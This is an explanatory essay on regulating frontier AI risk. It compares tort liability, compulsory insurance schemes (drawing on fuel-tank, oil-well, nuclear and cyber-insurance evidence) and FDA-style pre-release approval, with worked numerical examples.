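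The amount courts will award is also limited. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, note that legal constraints often keep fines from becoming very large, even when the harm is significant. An award of $45 billion to a few injured trial volunteers would be hard to defend on appeal.

Their model also casts doubt on the claim that penalties make good use of what developers know. A company divides its resources between finishing a product and investigating whether it is harmful. The regulator can act only after the product reaches the market, and it needs proof of harm to impose a fine. The company prefers not to investigate, whether the regulator would allow or ban a product whose harm is unknown. If the regulator would allow it, investigating can only expose the company to fines. If the regulator would ban it, the company could avoid the ban by proving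 how harmful the product is, but the maximum fine would then take all the profit.

That result assumes that harm stays hidden unless somebody investigates. When victims will discover the harm anyway, a company that pays for all harm has a good reason to discover it first. Figueroa and colleagues cite earlier work by Shavell that reaches this conclusion for strict liability. Liability should therefore give developers more reason to investigate obvious failures, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files, than harms that are hard to trace.

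### Causation, delay and irreversible harm

Tracing harm to a particular developer is often difficult because, as Tran (2026) points out in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, AI systems are opaque, change with use and pass between many parties. Suppose a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice. The local company is a fairly clear defendant, but it is legally unsettled whether the American developer is responsible. Even simple cases may not go forward. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal, but the claim did not proceed.

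Strict liability is only a partial answer, because victims still have to prove causation. Lawmakers can go further and presume that the AI system was at fault unless the developer shows otherwise. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive and its proposed AI Liability Directive, which it never adopted, both tried to ease victims' burden of proof. But loosening the causation requirement can also discourage useful activity. In Shavell's example, a polluting factory that has to pay for every cancer case in the area, including those it did not cause, may close even though it does more good than harm.

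Lawsuits may be unable to address some of AI's effects. Weil concedes that nobody could sue over election interference or the spread of misinformation. A developer that publishes its model may also help competitors catch up, which could push other companies into careless releases. Someone hurt by one of those releases could not plausibly sue the original developer. Liability also gives developers too little incentive to do safety research that benefits the whole industry, because a developer that makes a discovery gains only the reduction in its own damages. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies to address this public goods problem.

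Delay weakens deterrence even when the evidence survives. A company that discounts future costs at 15 percent a year treats $1 billion of damages due in ten years as a cost of about $247 million today. At 3 percent, a rate closer to what a government might use, the figure is about $744 million. Courts can add interest to the award, but they cannot collect from a company that has since closed or keeps its assets abroad. Weil proposes treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments.

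Irreversible harm raises the question of whether to wait for evidence at all. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) compares blocking an activity at the start with allowing it and reversing it later if it goes badly. In its model, a regulator should block an activity in advance only if the activity's expected value to society is negative and undoing it later would cost more than a certain amount. The model leaves out lawsuits, but its logic applies to any method that waits for harm.

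Suppose an activity has a 60 percent chance of yielding 10 a year and a 40 percent chance of losing 20. Its expected value in the first year is 6 − 8 = −2. After that year everyone knows which it is, and the activity can continue for five more years. A good activity brings 50 over those years, and the regulator pays k to end a bad one. The expected value of allowing the activity is therefore −2 + 0.6 × 50 − 0.4k, or 28 − 0.4k, which is positive when k is below 70. In that case the regulator should allow the activity despite the expected loss in the first year, because it will learn whether to let the activity continue.

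A developer can stop serving a model that runs on its own computers, so reversal may be easy in that case, but it cannot recall a model that strangers have already downloaded or undo a disaster that happens in the first year. Companies can also make reversal harder on purpose. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook integrating WhatsApp with its other services, which would make a breakup more expensive. The threat of later reversal can also deter companies from starting useful projects.

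In a letter about California's SB 1047, quoted by Weil, Anthropic favored "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" and accepted liability if a catastrophe occurred and its safety plan had fallen short of best practice. Weil also prefers deterrence but objects to both conditions. He objects to the first because a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody able to pay, and to the second because best practice may be inadequate.

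### Uncertain courts and minimum standards

Economists long treated liability and regulation as substitutes and recommended whichever cost less to run. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, a 1987 working paper that became an influential 1990 article, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen showed that a government might want both because a company may not know how much care a court will demand. They assume that companies neither go bankrupt nor escape suit, so their argument doesn't depend on either possibility.

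In their model, a company chooses its level of precaution under a negligence rule. The court's standard is right on average, but the company learns it only after an accident. Extra precaution reduces the expected harm the company might have to pay for and raises its chance of meeting the standard and paying nothing. If the company can predict the standard fairly precisely, a little extra care makes it almost certain to escape liability, so it takes more care than is worthwhile. If the standard could be almost anything, extra care barely changes the chance of escaping liability, and the company takes too little.

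A legal minimum can correct the second problem. Kolstad and colleagues assume that the authorities enforce the minimum perfectly and that no court will accept less. In an example that fits their assumptions, each unit of precaution costs $1 million, and x units reduce expected harm to $500 million divided by x². The total cost is therefore lowest at 10 units. The company considers every standard in the stated range equally likely.

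| Standard the company expects from the court | Legal minimum | Precaution the company takes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 12 | None | 11.6 |
| 0 to 20 | None | 9.2 |
| 0 to 20 | 5 | 10.0 |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 11.3 |

The best minimum in this example is 5, half the ideal level of precaution. The company goes beyond the minimum because it still fears the court, and the minimum makes it expect a stricter court, so a minimum of 10 would lead to too much precaution. In the first row the company is already too careful, and any minimum that affected its behavior would make matters worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the 1990 article, found that the argument needs one more, fairly mild assumption.

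Courts have barely begun to define reasonable care for frontier AI, so developers are closer to the wide range than the narrow one. The model therefore supports combining liability with modest minimum standards. It does not support a compliance defense that shields any developer meeting the minimum from liability, because the company in the third row would then stop at 5. Since the model assumes companies can always pay damages, it also does not show that a low minimum is enough for catastrophic risks.

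Kolstad and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier one by Shavell. In Shavell's account, liability is too weak because some companies escape suit or cannot pay, and regulation is too crude because the regulator does not know how much harm each company could do. A common minimum standard then ensures basic care from everyone, and the threat of damages induces more care from companies that could do greater harm. There are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator could study each one and set individual requirements, which makes the argument that regulation is too crude weaker for AI than for factories.

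### Testing, approval and withdrawal

In the models above, someone knows how dangerous the activity is. In *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018), neither the company nor the regulator knows whether a product is good or bad for society. The company pays for tests before release. After release, information keeps arriving at no extra cost. All the results are public, the company can pay any damages, and its profit before damages is the same whether the product is good or bad. Without any law, it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it.

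If the company captured all the benefits of a good product, making it pay for all the harm from a bad one would lead it to test, release and withdraw products as society would want. But a good product often benefits people who do not pay for it, and full liability then makes the company too cautious. Suppose a good product is worth 10 a year to society, a bad one costs society 20 a year, and the company earns 6 a year from either before damages. With damages of 26 a year, the company would lose the full 20 on a bad product but earn only 6 from a good one, so it would withdraw the product too early. With damages of 18, it would lose 12 on a bad product. Its gains and losses would then both be 60 percent of society's, so it would withdraw the product at the right time.

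The company would still test too little, because it pays for all the tests but receives only 60 percent of their value. Liability alone therefore cannot ensure that every decision is right. A regulator with power over approval and withdrawal can make those two decisions itself. The only remaining decision is how long the company keeps testing before it gives up.

Whether a company should face liability depends on how much a good product benefits outsiders. When these benefits are small, the company tests unpromising products for too long, because it stands to receive most of the gains and bears none of the harm. Adding liability corrects this. When the benefits are large, the company gives up too soon, and liability would discourage it further. Henry and colleagues conclude that the law should then drop liability and approve products on weaker evidence than would otherwise be ideal. Schwartzstein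 and Shleifer (2009) also argue for limiting liability in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*. Court errors make lawsuits unpredictable, which deters useful innovation, so complying with safety standards should sometimes reduce or remove a company's liability.

Henry and colleagues see this pattern in existing law. It relies mainly on liability for ordinary consumer products, mainly on approval for drugs, and on a mix of lenient certification and potentially large damages for aircraft. They rank the benefits to outsiders as lowest for ordinary products and highest for drugs, but they base this ranking on judgment rather than measurement.

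Lenient approval without liability is the best policy in the model if frontier AI brings society far more than developers earn from it, which is nearly the opposite of Weil's position. But harm in the model accumulates gradually and stops when the company withdraws the product. Henry and colleagues also consider a version in which harm arrives as a single event. In that version, the prospect of damages no longer makes the company withdraw the product, because the harm is already done, so the regulator has to order the withdrawal. An AI catastrophe would be closer to this version, and it would also violate the assumption that the company can pay the damages.

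### When developers are more optimistic than society

A developer responds to the penalty it expects, which may differ from the one a regulator would calculate. Suppose the company in the earlier example had $500 billion and could pay for the whole disaster, but believed that the precaution would cut the risk from 0.02 to 0.01 percent. It would expect to save only $50 million a year and would again refuse to spend $200 million. Optimism about risk can weaken deterrence as much as insolvency does, so disagreement about risk is an argument against liability as well as for it.

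*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this problem with a single developer that sells an AI system over two periods. The developer can release the system to everyone at once or test it on a limited number of users, and it can withdraw the system in the second period. The developer is at least as optimistic as society about the harm to outsiders, and the regulator cannot observe its beliefs.

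A tax equal to the harm that actually occurs, which works like strict liability, produces the best outcome if the developer and society hold the same beliefs, but fails if the developer is more optimistic. Suppose a system is worth 100 to its users, who pay the developer that amount. Society expects it to cause harm of 150, and the developer expects 40. The developer expects to keep 60 after tax, so it releases the system even though society expects a net loss of 50.

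In principle, the regulator could tax developers in advance for expected harm and add a correction for each developer's optimism. But more optimistic developers would owe more tax, so all developers would claim to be pessimists. Because the regulator cannot check these claims, it has to set a single tax rate for developers with different beliefs, which generally leads some of them to test on the wrong number of users.

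Limits on the number of users avoid this difficulty. The regulator first decides whether to permit a full release or only a test with a limited number of users. After seeing the test results, it approves the system or orders its withdrawal. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants to serve at least as many users as the limit allows.

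To see why testing helps, suppose the harm in the example is equally likely to be 50 or 250, and a test on 5 percent of users reveals which. The test has an expected loss of 5 percent of 50, or 2.5. If the harm is 50, a full release in the second period gains 50, and if it is 250, the regulator blocks the release. Testing therefore has an expected value of 25 − 2.5 = 22.5, compared with zero for an outright ban. Releasing the system to everyone and withdrawing it if necessary has an expected loss of 25, because all users are exposed in the first period. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a company choosing to run such a test itself.

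In their model, testing followed by approval also works when the developer's liability is limited to its revenue. A tax on actual harm fails in that case, even if everyone agrees about the risk. If a release can never be reversed, they recommend the simpler rule of permitting the system if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm and forbidding it otherwise.

Approval has the advantage partly because the model measures welfare by society's estimate of the risk, which the regulator shares. If the developer in the example were right that the expected harm is 40, stopping the release would forfeit a gain of 60. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability performs well when developers know much more than the regulator and the two largely agree about the risk. Their comparison also covers only taxes that rise steadily with the number of users. A tax that confiscated all revenue from any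 release above the permitted size would work as well as the approval rule, but it would effectively be a ban on those releases.

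## Compulsory insurance and industry pools

A liability insurer charges a company today for harm the company may cause later. If precautions lower the price, the company has a reason to take them before anyone gets hurt. Insurance priced this way reduced leaks from fuel tanks in Michigan, and a similar requirement in Texas drove out many small oil drillers who had been leaving others to clean up their damage. Cyber insurers, however, could not tell careful customers from careless ones and did little to improve security. Frontier AI currently looks more like the cyber case, and no insurer sells a policy nearly large enough to cover the worst disasters.

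### What a premium can do

The previous section described a developer with a 2 percent chance each year of owing $1 billion. An insurer that took over that risk would charge a premium of $20 million a year, ignoring overheads and profit. If a safeguard halves the risk and the insurer cuts the premium to match, the developer saves $10 million a year, starting at once. The threat of a lawsuit is weaker when the developer would pay only years later or underestimates its risk. A premium can correct for both problems because it is due now and depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk.

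None of this works if the insurer charges $20 million whether or not the developer installs the safeguard. That creates moral hazard, because installing the safeguard saves the insured developer nothing, whereas it would save an uninsured developer rich enough to pay for the harm $10 million a year in expected damages.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists remedies other than a risk-based premium. An insurer can set a deductible, inspect the customer's operations, insist on particular safeguards, or refuse to pay if the customer broke the terms of the policy. All of these except the deductible require the insurer to find out what the customer is doing. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance.

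Insurance also puts more money at stake when a company could not pay for a disaster itself. In the previous section, a developer with $50 billion in assets declined to spend $200 million a year to halve the 0.2 percent annual risk of a $500 billion disaster, because this would reduce its own expected loss by only 0.1 percent of its assets, or $50 million a year. If the law makes it buy insurance and the premium tracks the risk exactly, halving the risk also lowers its annual premium by 0.1 percent of the cover. The precaution then pays for itself once the policy covers $150 billion, which brings assets and cover together to $200 billion.

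| Cover | How the premium responds to the precaution | Developer's annual saving | Does it spend $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $50 million | No |
| $20 billion | Falls in line with the risk | $70 million | No |
| $150 billion | Falls in line with the risk | $200 million | Indifferent |
| $150 billion | Falls half as much as it should | $125 million | No |
| $150 billion | Stays the same | $50 million | No |
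| $300 billion | Falls half as much as it should | $200 million | Indifferent |

Nobody sells a $150 billion insurance policy. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most $20 billion of coverage across all its policies. American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion of spare capital against every risk they cover, and a single $150 billion policy would put about 14 percent of that at risk.

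The insurer could instead make the precaution a condition of cover. But an insurer with $20 billion at stake would save only $20 million a year in expected claims, so it has little financial reason to insist on a precaution that costs its customer $200 million. With the amount of cover insurers can offer, insurance can encourage only cheap precautions against very large disasters.

Compulsory insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Mackenzie Arnold point out that without liability, insurance gives a company little incentive to take care. If no court would hold the developer responsible, the insurer expects no claims, charges almost nothing and has no reason to inspect the developer. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) therefore recommends strict liability for some AI harms alongside its insurance proposals.

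### Fuel tanks and oil wells

The best evidence on risk-based premiums comes from gas stations. Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay at least $1 million for each leak, either by buying private insurance or by joining a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up compensation pools that paid for cleanup and charged every owner the same small fee, regardless of the tank's age, material or history of leaks. Fees in such schemes were typically around $100 per tank a year, and fuel taxes covered most of the three funds' costs.

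By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference to test whether pricing affects accidents, drawing on records of about 236,000 tanks from 1990 to 2003.

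Private insurers gave owners good reason to replace old tanks. One large insurer's 2004 price list ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner who replaced three 25-year-old tanks a year early would save about $3,300 in premiums, more than the roughly $2,700 it would cost to bring the spending forward. Under a state fund, the owner would have borne the same cost without saving anything on premiums.

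| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell in all three states as stricter federal standards for tanks took effect. But Michigan's rate fell further than Illinois's, by 1.53 leaks per 100 facilities, or 23 percent of Michigan's original rate. Across about 26,000 facilities, that is about 400 fewer leaks a year and more than 3,000 over eight years. Yin and colleagues estimate that this saved about $400 million, at an average of $125,000 per cleanup.

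The estimated number of leaks avoided depends on the comparison used, because Michigan started with more leaks and so had more room to reduce them. If its rate had dropped by 46 percent, as Illinois's did, it would have ended at 3.50 per 100 facilities. The actual rate was 0.94 lower, a reduction of more than a quarter, which implies about 2,000 leaks avoided instead of 3,000.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout, which took 16 percent of their tanks out of service. The rest came from stations that eventually closed; the two states lost stations at nearly the same rate, but those that closed in Michigan had leaked more. Owners might also have hidden leaks from private insurers to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because inspectors check for leaks whenever an owner removes a tank, and failing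 to report one can cost $11,000 a day. They still wanted other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

Owners had to be insured both before and after the change, so the study compares insurance that rewards care with insurance that does not. It provides little evidence on whether compulsory insurance works better than ordinary liability. A Texas law bears more directly on that question. In 2001 the state decided to require every oil and gas operator to back its obligations with a bond, under which a guarantor pays if the operator does not. The requirement applied to each operator when it renewed its annual license between March 2002 and February 2003. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the price of a bond depended on the operator's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage.

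Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small drillers cut production and did much less environmental damage after the rule took effect. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. According to the paper's online appendix, 28 percent of the smallest fifth of companies left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from about 17 percent the year before, while the figure for the largest fifth stayed at 7 percent. Companies leaving the industry had been abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month for the state to deal with, and this fell to about 3.

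Violations of water protection rules fell by nearly a quarter. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig, or by 51 percent when Boomhower uses neighboring Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout figures cover the whole state and cannot be matched to individual companies, so they are weaker evidence that small drillers became safer. But the number of abandoned wells and the pattern of exits fit the theory well, because they show that the rule had the most effect on companies with the least to lose.

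Companies later found ways around their cleanup duties. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarizes a study by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman of hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states. Five years after a sale, idle wells that had been sold were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than those that had not, and wells sold to small companies were the least likely. One motive for selling is to pass the cost of plugging to a buyer who may go bankrupt before paying it. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells in Texas. A rule requiring AI developers to carry insurance would face the same problem if they could move dangerous work to a thinly funded subsidiary or partner that the rule did not cover.

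These were small businesses with familiar risks. The smallest fifth of Texas drillers each took in less than $27,000 a year, and engineers knew how steel tanks corrode. Frontier developers are much richer, and insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. The Texas result is therefore a better guide to how compulsory insurance would affect a small AI start-up than to how it would affect Google.

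Insurance can also make a regulator's job easier. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, observe that agencies lack the staff to check every tank owner's precautions but can easily check whether the owner has a policy. For AI, this leaves the insurer with the hard task of judging whether a model is safe.

### Reactors and shared levies

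Nuclear power resembles frontier AI in having few operators and a small chance of enormous harm. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurance pays first after an American reactor accident. Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules have required each large plant site to carry $500 million of this insurance since January 2024. If the harm exceeds that, every reactor operator in the country owes a levy of up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5 percent surcharge. With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16.3 billion. The industry's liability stops there, and Congress has undertaken to decide what to do about any further losses.

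The two layers have very different effects on how careful operators are. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first layer, adjusts each plant's premium for its engineering and sends inspectors. The levy does not depend on who caused the accident. A company with one reactor would pay about 1 percent of the total whether the accident was at its own plant or another, so the levy gives it almost no extra reason to be careful. The prospect of losing its own reactor probably matters more. Operators can limit their levy payments to about $25 million per reactor each year, so victims might wait more than six years for the full amount.

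Insurers seem to have judged the risk of reactor accidents well. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that in the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government study estimated once in 20,000. The insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. Serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than 90 percent, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also inspecting the plants and could shut them down. Illinois had no private tank insurance and so could be compared with states that did, but no group of reactors operated without insurers, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement was due to them.

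An industry levy could come closer than any insurance policy on sale to the $200 billion needed in the earlier example. Suppose there are five developers. After a disaster, the one responsible loses its $50 billion and each of the other four owes $37.5 billion. The responsible developer still has only $50 billion at stake, so it would not pay for the $200 million precaution on its own. But the five together have $200 billion at stake, and the precaution would save them $200 million a year. They would break even by paying for it jointly, and would gain if the levy were slightly larger, provided that a shared body could inspect each member and make it take the precaution.

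Reactor owners insure some of their own losses through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Because the members pay for one another's accidents, they have a reason to want strict inspections, and their premiums can fund the inspectors.

### Why cyber insurers did little for security

Insurance against hacking was expected to work in much the same way, with insurers rewarding companies that protected their computers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, conclude that insurers' efforts over more than two decades largely failed to reduce their customers' exposure. They expect a similar result for many AI risks.

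One reason was a lack of data. Companies did not have to report most attacks, and they kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Insurers therefore began by covering mainly breaches of personal data, which state laws did require companies to report. Attackers also changed their methods. Insurers did not foresee the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they responded by doubling or tripling many premiums.

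Insurers also struggled to judge how well a company had protected itself. They relied on long questionnaires, which could establish that a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. An insurer that asked for a more thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor. Most insurers based premiums on the customer's revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security often paid no less. Fuel-tank insurers could base premiums on a tank's age and material because both were easy to verify and strongly linked to leaks.

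Some insurers made it harder to learn from attacks. The lawyers they supplied after an incident sometimes kept investigators' findings out of the written record, so that nobody could use them in court. This reduced the customer's liability without making another attack less likely, and it left insurers unsure which safeguards worked. Trout accepts this criticism and agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that companies should have to disclose more. Both see California's reporting requirements for AI developers as a step in the right direction.

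Sources disagree about how bad cyber insurance's record is. Trout notes that insurers have priced the risk well overall. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32 percent of that year's premiums in claims. Insurers have also started to scan customers' systems continuously and to require measures such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with helping to make this authentication standard.

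Profits are poor evidence of safety, since an insurer can charge careless and careful customers the same and still make money if the premium covers the average loss. The spread of multi-factor authentication is better evidence, though other pressures on companies probably encouraged it too. None of the cyber insurance studies described here has a comparison as clean as the one between Michigan and Illinois, so the case against cyber insurance rests mostly on how insurers behaved rather than on measurements of how many attacks they prevented.

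### What insurers cover for AI in 2026

Many businesses already have some protection against everyday AI failures through insurance policies that don't mention AI. A technology company's professional liability policy may pay if its software agent writes faulty code or makes an unauthorized trade. A general liability policy may pay if AI built into a physical product injures someone. Trout reported in late 2025 that brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far. When the wording is ambiguous, courts tend to side with the policyholder.

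That gives insurers a reason to make the wording explicit, and some have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy language for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and Trout's employer are starting to offer the missing cover. Their typical customers are young companies that sell AI tools and need to reassure corporate buyers.

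Insurers have good reason to be cautious about covering AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 assessment of generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. The technology failed three and had difficulty meeting five more. CSIS considers lack of information the most serious failure. Insurers cannot see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for or whether the safeguards it describes exist.

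Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payout for any one event. In January 2026 Trout wrote that even OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough insurance because insurers were reluctant to cover lawsuits for billions of dollars over harms much smaller than a catastrophe.

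Insurers who did offer catastrophic cover would charge a great deal for it. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a policy for a few hundred million dollars to cost 6 to 10 percent of its limit each year, and doubts that they would offer much more than $500 million of cover. Typical cyber policies cost 0.05 to 0.5 percent of their limit. At a rate of 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. If the true risk of a full claim were 0.2 percent, the expected payout would be $4 million, so most of the price would reflect the insurer's uncertainty.

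Such a high price could encourage care if the insurer lowered it for safer developers. Halving a $200 million premium would save a developer $100 million a year, compared with $2 million for halving a $4 million premium. But an insurer that charges 50 times the expected loss because it cannot judge the risk is unlikely to know which precautions to reward with a discount.

Investors might supply money that insurers won't. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but cost investors their money if a specified disaster occurs. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. The proposed bonds are also meant to push developers toward stricter safety standards. That would require investors to distinguish safe developers from dangerous ones, which insurers can't yet do.

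### A narrow mandate and a mutual

Trout argues that governments should not wait for this market to mature by itself. A badly designed insurance mandate would achieve little, however, so Trout contrasts two versions:

| | Weak mandate | Trout's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and businesses that use their models | The few developers at the frontier |
| What it covers | A wide range of mostly small harms | Named catastrophic risks |
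| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers may not exclude biological attacks, infrastructure failures and similar disasters |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Only highly rated insurers that the developer does not own |

Small harms need less attention because customers already punish companies for faulty products and existing insurance covers many of the losses. The ban on using a subsidiary as the insurer matters because large companies often insure themselves this way. If Google pays an insurer it owns, the money stays within Google, so no outsider has capital at risk or a reason to inspect.

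Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell $2 billion of this cover. Trout proposes that the developers form a mutual, as the reactor owners did. If they don't, the government could make insurers set up a joint underwriting association to share a risk that none of them wants alone. An association would cost developers more, because a mutual returns its surplus to its members, so the threat of one might persuade them to cooperate.

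Trout prefers a single specialized insurer to a competitive market. If one of several insurers pays for safety research, its competitors can use the results and undercut its prices. A single insurer keeps more of the benefit. Trout cites research on Swiss building insurance showing that monopoly insurers spent more on preventing losses. An AI mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, which would ease the shortage of expertise that cyber insurers faced.

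A single insurer can also discourage safety improvements. Under negligence law, courts often judge a company by what the rest of its industry does. If one insurer covers the whole industry, better practice at one company can expose all the insurer's other customers to lawsuits for falling behind. The insurer then has a reason to keep the common standard low. Strict liability removes this reason, which is why Trout wants it for the catastrophes that the mandate covers.

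The amount of cover is the weakest part of the proposal. The developer in the earlier example, with assets of $50 billion, would save $52 million a year from the precaution if it had a $2 billion policy, compared with $50 million without one. An insurer that owes at most $2 billion also has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $100 billion or $500 billion. Trout accepts that insurance would do little to make the largest developers pay for more of the harm they cause, and relies on the other effects of insurance. A mutual could pay for research that no single developer would fund, and it would employ people solely to think about disasters that optimistic founders neglect. Precautions against a $2 billion accident may also prevent some much larger ones.

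How much a mutual would spend on this depends on how likely a $2 billion claim is. If the chance is 0.2 percent a year, research that halved the risk at five developers would save the mutual $10 million a year. If smaller catastrophes were ten times as likely, it would save $100 million. Trout also suggests that the government could cover losses beyond what insurers can bear and charge developers a risk-based premium for it. This could in principle supply the rest of the $150 billion, but the premium would become a tax, and officials would have to estimate the risk.

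### Pricing, lobbying and crowding out

Two research organizations, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, supported Trout's article. Trout reports finishing the work before joining the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and receiving no money from the company for it. An insurance mandate would still benefit companies in that business, so Trout's answers to critics deserve the same scrutiny as any interested party's.

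The first objection is that insurers cannot price the risk of a particular AI system. Trout concedes that this will be hard, but replies that insurers can require specific safeguards even when they cannot price them. They can also charge by company size and scale of deployment. Such a premium would not reward a careful developer, but it would discourage all developers from deploying too much too quickly. It works less well for a frontier developer whose most dangerous model is still in internal use, since neither revenue nor customer numbers would reflect the danger.

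Insurers have handled unfamiliar catastrophes better when they knew they were covering them. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Many property insurers had not realized that their policies exposed them to a pandemic, and they lost heavily. This supports Trout's demand that a mandate name the disasters it covers and make insurers search for new ones, but it is less reassuring about AI risks that nobody has thought of.

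Another worry is that insurers, once they have to pay for AI disasters, will lobby to limit developers' liability. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side and that courts tend to award more against insured defendants. A study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s also found little sign that insurers influenced them. But those insurers had many kinds of customers with conflicting interests. A mutual owned by a handful of AI developers would share their interest in lower liability and would represent the whole industry.

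Effective private insurers might leave governments with less reason to build expertise. Trout takes this concern seriously and says a full answer would need a separate paper. The reply so far is that insurers and governments can support each other, as when car insurers lobbied the American government to require airbags. The older insurance schemes also ran alongside public rules. Michigan's tank owners had to meet federal standards for corrosion and leak detection, Texas drillers needed a state license, and reactor operators still answer to federal inspectors. None of these cases shows what happens when insurers are the only ones checking.

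## Approval before release

Under an approval system, a company may not release a product until an authority has examined evidence of its safety and approved the release. American experience with medical devices suggests that strict approval is worthwhile for new, high-risk products but often not for old ones whose dangers are well known. Frontier AI models are new and potentially dangerous, which favors approval. But no test for them is as informative as a clinical trial, and a model can do harm before its developer asks permission to release it.

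### Testing backed by a veto

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto. The regulator makes the company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new drugs this way. Each power is of little use without the other, because a regulator with no veto could not stop a company from ignoring bad results, and one with no test results would have to guess which products to block.

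Approval also shifts the burden of proof to the company. A victim who sues has to prove that the company caused the harm. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes a scheme under which a company's activity is unlawful until the company shows that it meets the rules. This matters most when nobody knows whether a product is safe, because the company can sell such a product if it only risks lawsuits, but not if it needs approval.

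A company that needs approval before release has a reason to investigate its product, because it loses sales if it doesn't understand it. Fines can discourage investigation, as in the model by Figueroa and colleagues. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites Amy Kapczynski's observation that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to study them. The institute sees a parallel with today's opaque AI systems, whose makers can treat fines as a budget item.

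A company that expects to release more products has a further reason to behave well. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they repeatedly need the regulator's good opinion. Frontier developers, which replace their models often, would be in a similar position. Drug companies also pay for the experiments, which cost far more than the regulator's decision. Much of the advance spending in an approval system is therefore not in the agency's budget.

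### Two kinds of error

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by holding back a safe one. Suppose a product would bring society a benefit of 100 if safe and a loss of 400 if harmful. Approving it is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 20 percent, where the expected benefit (0.8 × 100) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 400). Officials who count only a tenth of the lost benefit, because nobody blames them for the rest, would approve it only if the chance were below about 2.4 percent.

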